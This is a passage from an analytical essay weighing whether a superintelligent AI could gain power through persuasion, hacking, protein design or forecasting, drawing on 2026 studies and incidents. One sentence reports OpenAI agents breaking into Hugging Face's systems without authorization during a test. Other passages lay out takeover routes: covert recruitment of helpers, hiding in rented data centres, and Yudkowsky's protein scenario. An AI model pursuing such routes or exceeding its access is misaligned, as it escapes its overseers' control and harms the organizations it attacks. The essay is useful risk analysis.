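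In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or attentive questions than on facts, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones.

### Model size, personal data and accuracy

The instruction to argue from facts came from an earlier, larger study without human persuaders. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes one AI more persuasive than another. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political stances.

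Larger models were slightly more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best models of early 2025 moved people by 10.6 points. If the trend continued, a model trained with a million times as much computation would reach about 20. How developers trained a model after its initial training on text mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive. When this second model picked the replies, a small open model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o.

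This suggests that an AI would become more persuasive mainly by learning from its successes and failures with people, which takes a great many conversations. A superintelligence might need fewer, but these results don't show that greater general intelligence alone would make an AI more persuasive.

Personal data helped even less. Models that knew a participant's opinions, reasons or demographic details gained 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization gained more than one. That counts against the idea that an AI could look someone up and find an argument they can't resist, although the models had much less data than years of someone's email would provide. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, also note that findings on personalization conflict, since one earlier study found messages written for a person's psychological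 profile significantly more persuasive.

More persuasive AI tended to be less accurate. When researchers in the 2025 study told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. But participants were bad at noticing false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants felt the partner had lied. An AI indifferent to the truth would therefore gain little from lying on such topics, but lying would also do little to raise suspicion.

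*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) complicates the idea that AI persuades by supplying information. The study tested seven models on 19,145 people, on the topics of immigration and the minimum wage. Instructions to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations in which the model urged a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, were associated with larger changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers was not. This is only a correlation, and a model may suggest action mostly to people who are already changing their minds. Still, the study shows that adding facts does not reliably make a model more persuasive, even if removing most of its words makes it less persuasive.

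The same experiments found that chatbots were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements. On immigration, they raised support by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a video. But the video lasted at most a minute, while the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least in both experiments, although all were leading models of their time, so persuasiveness depends on more than general ability.

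### From an average shift to a chosen person

The AI beat world champion debaters, but the measured effects fall far short of an ability to manipulate people at will. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a minority changed their minds completely, and neither amounts to control over a person chosen in advance. Among the opponents who talked with the AI, 52% still did not support its side afterward, although doing so would have required no sacrifice.

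The participants had also agreed to be paid to talk with a stranger. A real target could close the window, or ask a colleague or spouse what they thought. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage over human strangers may not hold against persuaders the listener already knows and trusts.

Manipulation might work where argument fails. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets round that process by deceiving them. Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. The model could change what people believed and did, but using such techniques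 more often did not consistently make it more successful. The experiment therefore gives no sign of a set of tricks that works on everyone, at least within one short conversation.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes in moral judgments that lasted at least two weeks. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

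How much this matters depends on what the AI needs. To get a payment or an unlocked door, it needs someone to agree only once. The charity, for example, kept the money from the first round. If the AI needs someone's help for months, it has to keep persuading them, which it could do by talking to them every day.

### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Repeated contact with an AI might persuade people more than a single conversation does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 Americans who used a purpose-built chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks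 and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a proposal for $1,500 a month, those shifts would be 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few openings to raise the subject. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it, even though the researchers had added features to the site to prompt talk about economics. But the estimated effect on people who did get the message was still only 0.068, so rarity isn't the full explanation. A passing remark is also a much weaker treatment than a long argument. Participants rated the covert chatbot as more biased than the normal one and were less willing to keep using it.

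Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the results of persuasion studies have not carried over to the real world at all. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks this is probably right but stresses that it is hard to know. He also counts relationship-building and deception as persuasion, and debating policy with a stranger tests neither.

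The experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that an AI cannot easily change minds by slipping remarks into conversations about something else. This is only limited evidence against the claim about power, because an AI that wanted help could approach people as an employer, a customer or a friend, and its request would then be a natural subject of conversation.

### Friendship and fraud

People can become more attached to an AI even as they enjoy it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a model every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act either warmer and more eager for a relationship or colder and more formal. The warm versions became less engaging over the month, yet people grew sadder about parting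 from them and more interested in having an AI companion in future. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person showed a pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. The warmest version produced less attachment than a moderately warm one.

Giving the model a memory of earlier chats mostly made no difference. But *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day experiment with 992 people, found that personalized models changed how people sought advice and shared information.

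People's attachment to an AI gives it some leverage over them. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions described feeling pressure to reassure the companion and to stay in the relationship or return to it. These accounts come from people who had chosen to have a companion.

Fraud comes closer to the kind of persuasion a takeover would need, because victims act against their own interests for a stranger. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied scams in which criminals build a friendship or romance by text over weeks and then push a fake investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted with one human and one AI, believing both were human. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) complied with the AI's request and four (18%) with the human's. Volunteers also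 trusted the AI more.

The size of that gap is very uncertain because so few people took part. The two partners also recommended different apps, and the humans were university staff with six hours of training rather than professional criminals. The interviews are stronger evidence that the method works outside a laboratory. Gressel and colleagues spoke with 145 people from inside scam operations and found that these operations already used language models widely. In one operation they mapped, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly through text conversations that a model could take over. Insiders expected humans to keep the last step, taking the money, because it requires improvisation and they considered it too important to delegate.

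### Many people or one person

Scammers succeed without being able to control any particular person. They contact a great many people, drop those who seem unpromising, and concentrate on the rest. An AI could do the same with far more conversations at once. Suppose that only one person in a thousand would agree to some request, and that each decides independently. The chance that at least one of *n* people agrees is

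*1 − 0.999ⁿ*

which is about 99% for 5,000 people. A modest advantage in persuasion would improve these odds, and so would an offer of payment, which none of these experiments tested.

By the same arithmetic, if one person in a thousand reports the request to the police, the chance of at least one report is also about 99%. Scammers can often tolerate this because the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of them, according to an estimate cited by Gressel and colleagues. It would be a much bigger problem for an AI in Bostrom's covert phase, because its developers could switch it off or retrain it after a single credible report. The AI would have to choose people who were likely to agree and unlikely to talk, and the weak results on personalization give no reason to think current systems are good at this.

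Approaching many people also helps only when any of them could do the task, such as renting a server or receiving a parcel. If the plan depends on one engineer with access to one system, the AI's chances depend on how well it can persuade that engineer.

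## AI-assisted hacking in 2026

The other half of the claim about power is hacking. An AI that could not persuade the engineer might break into the engineer's computer instead. Nobody has seen anything like Bostrom's hacking superpower, which would mean beating all the world's defenders at once. But criminals and state-sponsored groups used AI agents to attack real organizations throughout the autumn of 2026, and those attacks give some idea of how much AI helps attackers.

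### Why software is open to attack

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program or its setup that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, such as read a private file. Large programs have millions of lines of code. Programmers can test whether a program does what its users want, but testing that it does nothing else is much harder, because nobody can list everything an attacker might try. So almost every large program contains flaws that nobody has found yet.

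Finding a flaw in a program takes reading and experimenting, which an AI can do around the clock. Exploiting the flaw to get into a system takes further work, and many flaws turn out to be unreachable or useless to an intruder. Fixing the flaw often takes longest. The program's maintainers have to confirm the report, correct the code without breaking anything that depends on it, and publish an update, called a patch. Every organization that uses the program then has to install the patch, and a hospital may put this off for months if it means switching off equipment that patients need. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch for hints about where the flaw was.

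### Attacks on real organizations

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers took AI agents that security professionals use for authorized tests and ran them on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or on commercial models through illegally resold access. The agents search for weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than people and cost little to run. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

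On December 5, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of similar campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order directs the agency to use the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI did not name victims or say how many incidents there were.

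People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). One of the tools involved came out in July as free software for security testing, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8 but kept spreading. By late November, a count of its control panels visible on the internet had reached 8,427, and 7,596 of them had first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

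AI agents can carry out an attack without a human attacker. Chan and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without authorization.

The steepest rise on record in reported breaches comes from Japan, where companies must report breaches of personal data within days. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *Recent Trends in Leaks of Personal Data through Unauthorized Access* (2026) lists 163 to 185 reports a month in the spring, 303 in September, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in those 16 days. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the Commission's figures do not count those separately.

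The number of attacks in Japan probably rose less than the number of reports, because a company and the contractor that handles its customers' data may both report the same breach. On November 13, an attack on one provider of online customer services affected about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). A private survey cited there counted 52 breaches at such providers in November, compared with fewer than 10 a month until the summer. These breaches also matter for the claim about power, because an attacker who gets into the right company may reach thousands of others.

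### More than 100,000 flaws

By November 13, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs*. Another tracker counted slightly fewer, up from 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search code for flaws. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

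VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 495 flaws that attackers first exploited in the first half of the year. Flaws found with AI's help were no more dangerous than others, since attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, a VulnCheck researcher concluded that, so far, the best AI models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

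The low percentage is only partly reassuring, because if the number of flaws doubles and the same share is exploited, defenders must prepare for twice as many attacks. The actual increase in attacks seems to be smaller. Martin Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the American government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Attackers had already exploited one of the 1,415 flaws addressed by Microsoft's October updates.

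Attackers are also getting faster. The median time between the publication of a flaw and the first known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, by VulnCheck's count. Google's researchers found that attackers had exploited 141 flaws by the end of August, more than in all of 2025. They attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly turning serious flaws into working attacks, and less to a flood of flaws that the software's makers did not know about, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. (Google and VulnCheck use different standards, so their totals don't match.)

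The recent exploitation figures may also rise with time. If half of the flaws that attackers eventually exploit are first exploited more than 80 days after publication, many of those published since September have not been exploited yet. A low exploitation rate for flaws published in November is therefore weak evidence of how many will eventually be exploited.

AI also finds far more possible flaws than these counts include. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its program for searching software with AI, according to VulnCheck's report on the first half of the year. By November 9, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with only 442 published flaws, as Cornelißen notes. Some of the other findings may be duplicates or harmless, and the software's maintainers may not have confirmed the rest yet.

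### The Zero Energy test

The attackers mostly used cheap models and old weaknesses, so their results are weak evidence of what the best AI systems could do. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has studied this with simulated networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest network the institute had built.

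Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier tests, the Institute had deliberately left a way in for the models to find, but here it left none and followed many standard defensive practices. The models had no human help, and the Institute had disabled the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

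| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, an approach the Institute had not seen before in its simulations. As recently as April, it had reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The British government had not expected anything to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

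The test was easier than a real attack in some important ways, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. No security team was watching the network or responding. A setup mistake also gave the models more access than the Institute intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud systems, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. The Institute did not time human experts on the same task, so we can't compare the models with them.

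*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14 to 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". Astra's higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty ratings are rough, but both models' failure on the elite challenges counts against the idea that current AI can break into anything.

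OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, and the AI Security Institute thinks its results support this. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence for the second ability, but a superintelligence that wanted to control much of the world would need something closer to the first.

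Attackers will probably soon have models this good. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on a simulated network attack. A long test run cost $1.19 with one open model and about $85 with an older Claude model. If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, anyone could download a comparable model by mid-2027. But the AI Security Institute cautions that the earlier gap does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

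### What happens when both sides improve

Defenders can use the same models. Engineers at the AI Security Institute spent two weeks using them to search a test version of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. He also warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the following months, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. David Chismon, a technical leader at the agency, expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

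The longer term could look different. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) modelled how the balance changes as both sides invest more in a conflict. In their simple models of both ground invasions and attacks through software flaws, growing investment favours the attacker when it is low and the defender once it is high enough.

A small calculation shows why this could happen with software. Suppose that a program has *N* flaws, that an attacker finds each of them with probability *a*, and that the defender finds and fixes each of them first with probability *d*. If these chances are independent, the expected number of flaws left for the attacker to use is

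*N × a × (1 − d)*

If AI makes both sides equally good, *a* and *d* rise together. With 100 flaws, the attacker can expect 9 usable ones when both probabilities are 10%, 25 when they are 50%, 9 again at 90%, and only 1 at 99%. At first, better AI mostly helps the attacker find flaws that the defender has missed, but eventually the defender misses very few.

The defender has to fix nearly every flaw, though, because a single one may be enough for the attacker. If the defender fixes 99% of them, the attacker still has a 63% chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw. At 99.9%, the chance is about 10%.

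Slow patching makes this worse. If only a share *i* of organizations has installed the fixes, the expected number for an average organization becomes *N × a × (1 − d × i)*. With both abilities at 99% and nine in ten organizations up to date, it is about 11 instead of 1, and further improving the AI on both sides hardly changes it. The remaining obstacles are budgets, old equipment and people who postpone updates. AI could help with some of this, for example by testing whether a patch will break anything, but someone still has to be willing to shut the machine down to install it.

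It is hard to tell where on this curve the world is now. Security researchers at Cisco Talos, whose figures Hinton reports, expect the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code. That would be a sign that defenders were catching up. But people and AI systems write new code with new flaws every day.

The calculation also assumes that both sides are equally capable, which might not hold for a superintelligence that appeared suddenly. Suppose it found all 100 flaws while the defenders' weaker AI found 90 of them, leaving 10 it could use. Becoming a thousand times more intelligent would not give it any more, because it would already have found them all.

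However, it might discover kinds of weakness that nobody had thought to look for, which would make *N* larger. Encryption is the most consequential example, because much of the internet relies on the same few mathematical problems being hard to solve. According to Geo News, Anthropic revealed around the beginning of December that its Claude models had found a new method for attacking some of these problems, though the company saw no immediate threat. A much better method could expose many systems at once, and replacing the encryption in all of them would take far longer than patching one program.

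### From getting in to staying in control

An intruder who breaks into a system can lose control of it once its owners notice, because they can change the passwords, disconnect machines or restore everything from a backup. These steps can't undo the copying of a secret document, and stolen money may be impossible to recover. But an AI that needed to use a company's computers for a year would have to go unnoticed for that long or make itself very hard to remove.

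The AI-assisted attacks of the autumn were easy to notice. The NCSC called them "noisy", because agents that rapidly try everything leave many traces, but it warned that future tools might focus more on stealth. The FBI advises organizations to automate isolating affected machines and cancelling stolen credentials, because waiting for a person to decide would take too long. Zero Energy did not test whether a model can avoid detection. Irregular included evasion in its set of 22 smaller exercises, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, but solving a short exercise once is much easier than staying hidden from people who are looking for an intruder.

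Some important systems are not connected to the internet, but that does not make them completely safe. Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant around 2010, reached machines that had no internet connection. This took long and expensive preparation, most likely by governments, and somebody probably had to carry the program into the plant. An AI could try to recruit such a person, but it might not succeed.

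Attackers can reach other industrial equipment through a company's ordinary network. *Cooling Tower*, another of the AI Security Institute's simulations, imitates an industrial control system. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, succeeding in 3 of 10 tries, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The head of the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, according to the agency's *Cyber chief* (2026).

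Such attacks could do enormous damage. But damaging a power grid is easier than running one against the wishes of its operators, who can go to the substations and work the switches by hand. An AI that wanted electricity for itself would gain nothing by causing a blackout. It would need the operators to keep working, so they would have to be unaware of it, not mind it, or be too afraid to stop. Hacking alone can only keep them unaware, and only until someone finds out. The weakest part of the hacking argument is therefore the step from entering many systems to controlling whatever the AI needs. An attacker who can steal from or sabotage almost any organization has a great deal of power and could use it to threaten people, but still depends on them to keep things running.

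### The hardware a large model needs

An AI that escaped from its developers would also need computers to run on. In the FAQ, Alexander imagines a superintelligence copying itself across the world's computers, which would make it nearly impossible to switch off. Ordinary malicious programs can spread this way because they are small, unlike the largest AI models.

Developers seldom publish the sizes of their best models, but a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) would fill 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. A chip built for AI data centres holds roughly 100 to 300 gigabytes, so the model would need about four to ten chips just to fit, and more to serve many tasks at once. The graphics card in a good home computer might hold 16 gigabytes.

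The AI could try to split itself across about 63 hacked home computers, but it would have to pass its intermediate results through all of them to produce each word or part of a word. If each transfer over the internet took a fiftieth of a second, each word would take more than a second. A data centre can produce dozens of words in that time. The AI could make up for some of the delay by working on many things in parallel, but each line of thought would still be slow, and the whole group would stall whenever one computer went offline.

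These limits apply to today's designs. A superintelligence might fit most of its ability into a much smaller model, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts. A superintelligence could also leave small, less capable programs on ordinary machines while the main system ran elsewhere. Chan and colleagues think more capable systems might form persistent, hard-to-contain networks outside their operators' infrastructure.

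Until such a small model exists, the obvious place for an AI to hide is a data centre. There are far fewer data centres than computers, and their owners can cut the power, but they would have to know which work to stop. An AI with money could rent chips under a false name, and its work might look much like any other customer's. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities more carefully, although attackers this autumn got around such checks by buying illegally resold access to AI models.

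## Protein design and the limits of acting from a computer

An AI that had found a data centre to run in could still only run programs and send messages. To make or move physical objects, it would need people or machines to carry out its instructions. Something like this happened on a small scale in 2026, when OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 models designed new proteins and an outside laboratory made and tested them. The results appeared on November 24 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*.

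In a scenario by Yudkowsky, which Bostrom retells in his chapter on superpowers, an AI uses proteins to go from an internet connection to its own means of production with the help of one person. It works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to companies that make DNA to order, and gets someone to mix the vials that arrive, through payment or deception. The resulting proteins assemble into a primitive machine, which builds better machines. The scenario requires designs that work, and OpenAI's experiment gives some idea of how often they currently do.

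### From a design to a test tube

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which living things use about 20 kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what it sticks to. Many drugs work by sticking to a protein in the body and blocking it, so designing a small protein that sticks to a chosen target is a common early step in drug research. This has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*.

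OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five human proteins and asked for a small protein that would bind to each. The model worked by reasoning and writing ordinary code. For one target, a receptor on immune cells, it first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote programs to look for shapes and amino acids that would support the fit, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

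A specialized biology model then chose the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes, and two others filtered out candidates that looked unlikely to work, as Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*. Everything had happened on computers until OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs and measured whether they bound.

Thirty-five of the designs, or 10.9%, bound their targets. Every target got at least one binder, but 18 of the 35 were for a single target and the hardest target got only one. At the average rate, someone who makes 26 designs has about a 95% chance that at least one will bind. If each target received about 64 designs, the rate was around 28% for the easiest target and under 2% for the hardest, so the same 95% chance would take about ten designs for the easiest and about 190 for the hardest.

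A rate of 11% is respectable but not the best available. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program, reported 19%, as 凤凰网 notes. In August, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had produced binders for 14 of 15 targets, with 22% to 35% of the designs binding. These comparisons are rough because the targets differed, and Claude also used a different method. Horsman (2026) points out in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude ran many specialized programs that protein designers already use, and followed a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) explaining how to run such a project. Much of the expertise was in those tools and instructions.

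Binding is also only a first step. According to Faisal, OpenAI published no data on how tightly its proteins bind, whether they do anything useful once attached, or whether they are toxic.

### What reasoning replaced

A chain of 60 amino acids can have about 10^78 different sequences, and almost none of them would bind to a given target. GPT-6.2 and the specialized models did nearly all of the search by narrowing these to 322 candidates. But they could not predict which 35 of the candidates would work, so Onava had to make all 322.

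For a company with a laboratory this hardly matters, because the laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once. It matters a lot for an AI that wants to get by without testing. Suppose that a device needs five new proteins, that each design works with a probability of 10.9%, and that the chances are independent. The probability that the first design for all five works is

*0.109⁵ ≈ 1 in 65,000*

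If somebody instead tests 26 designs for each of the five proteins, or 130 in a single round, the chance of finding at least one working design for each rises to about 77%. That figure only covers binding, though, and a machine that builds other machines would have many more ways to fail.

The hit rate will probably rise. When OpenAI's models redesigned parts of antibodies that were already known to bind, 66% to 70% of the new versions still bound. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded in 43.7% of cases on a computer benchmark for building proteins around a required feature, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but no laboratory has tested those designs yet.

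The antibody result is better partly because the models started from something that earlier experiments had shown to work. In predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, OpenAI's best internal model scored 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a dedicated program scored 0.93. Such specialized programs also depend on earlier experiments, because they learn from large databases that biologists spent decades filling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs tend to come in fields with strong existing data, such as structural biology.

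Reasoning can replace an experiment when older experiments already contain the answer, or when known laws allow somebody to calculate it. Physicists know the equations that govern the atoms in a protein. But with known methods on ordinary computers, the work of solving them exactly grows exponentially with the number of particles, so chemists use approximations and check them in the laboratory. A superintelligence might find much better approximations, and it would surely learn more from the existing data than people have. It might then design binders that almost always work. Predicting what a new protein does to a whole human body over five years is harder, because many of the relevant measurements don't exist. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, makes the general point that inference cannot supply a measurement nobody has made.

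### Beginners at the bench and a growing backlog

Someone also has to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with the internet and leading language models or with the internet alone. A core set of laboratory tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with the models and 6.6% of the others, and the difference was not significant. Only nine people completed the tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and the models are now more than a year old. The result is still a reason not to assume that an AI can make any willing stranger skilled at laboratory work. An AI with money would do better to hire people who already have the skills.

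However, skilled people are short of time. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that for about 44%, the main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

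A growing backlog means that ideas arrive faster than anyone can test them, not that experiments have become slower. Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the survey did not look at how good the untested ideas were, but he suspects that many are worth considering. *Conjecture Machines* (Google DeepMind, 2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

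Laboratory work can limit how much AI speeds up research. A project might need six months of work at a computer and then four months in a laboratory. If AI makes the computer work instantaneous, the project still takes four months, so it runs only 2.5 times as fast. But AI could also choose better experiments, which would reduce the number needed even if each one took just as long. If half of the laboratory work turned out to be unnecessary, the project would take two months and run five times as fast.

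Robots could take over some of the rest. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual automated laboratories, told Hall that automation still works mostly for some chemistry experiments and is much harder for anything involving animals. Automated laboratories can be extremely expensive, but testing is expensive even when people do it. Horsman estimates that Anthropic's project used 12,500 hours of computing on high-end chips and probably more than $100,000 of laboratory tests. If an hour on such a chip costs $3, the computing cost about $37,500.

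### Why better measurements buy so little forecast

Some things would stay out of an AI's reach even if it had all the laboratories it wanted. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to completely different results. In 2023 research for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger argued that this limits what any intelligence can predict. His example was pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's path grows roughly fivefold with each bounce off a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to about the size of the bumpers, and nobody can predict where the ball will go next.

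The same reasoning gives a formula for how far ahead a forecast can reach. If errors double every *T* days, an initial error *e₀* grows to *e₀ × 2^(t/T)* after *t* days. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size *E*, which happens after

*t = T × log₂(E ÷ e₀)*

days. Measuring *k* times more precisely makes *e₀* smaller by a factor of *k*, and therefore adds *T × log₂ k* days. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements 1,000 times better then add 2 × log₂ 1,000, or about 20 days. Making them another 1,000 times better adds another 20. To see a whole extra year ahead, forecasters would need measurements about 10^55 times better, which is far beyond anything physics allows.

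The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this. Errors in small features, such as a single thunderstorm, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, so each further gain in precision extends the forecast by less than the one before. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there may be a fixed limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted, however precise the measurements. Estimates of that limit for day-to-day weather are often around two weeks.

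A superintelligence would still forecast better than we do, because it could correct mistakes in the models as well as in the measurements. It could also predict averages despite chaos, just as anyone can predict that July in Chicago will be warmer than January. But Heninger argues that once forecasters have a good model, being a million times more intelligent does not let them forecast a million times further ahead.

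The usual reply is that an agent can steer a system it cannot predict. A pilot flying through turbulence cannot predict which way the next gust will push the plane, but corrects for each one as it comes. A good pinball player catches the ball on a flipper and aims again. If an agent in the weather example could measure and correct once a day, the error would grow by a factor of only about 1.4 between corrections, even after ten years. Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s, NASA sent an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel by using the Moon's gravity and a few small, well-timed manoeuvres.

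I think this reply is right about many systems, but it replaces a problem of prediction with a problem of control. The pilot has instruments and a working rudder. An AI trying to control next month's weather would need equipment that could repeatedly push the air in the right places, and nobody has such equipment. Even with it, the AI could aim each push only as far ahead as its forecast reached.

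Human affairs are somewhere in between. An AI could constantly influence them with messages and money, but people influence them too, and they react to what the AI does. Nobody has measured how quickly forecasting errors grow in politics, so we can't put a number on how far ahead an AI could predict. It could often avoid the problem by choosing plans that don't depend on the forecast, such as giving money to both candidates in an election when it can't tell which will win.

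### Which goals does "almost any goal" include?

How much of the claim about power survives depends on what a goal requires.

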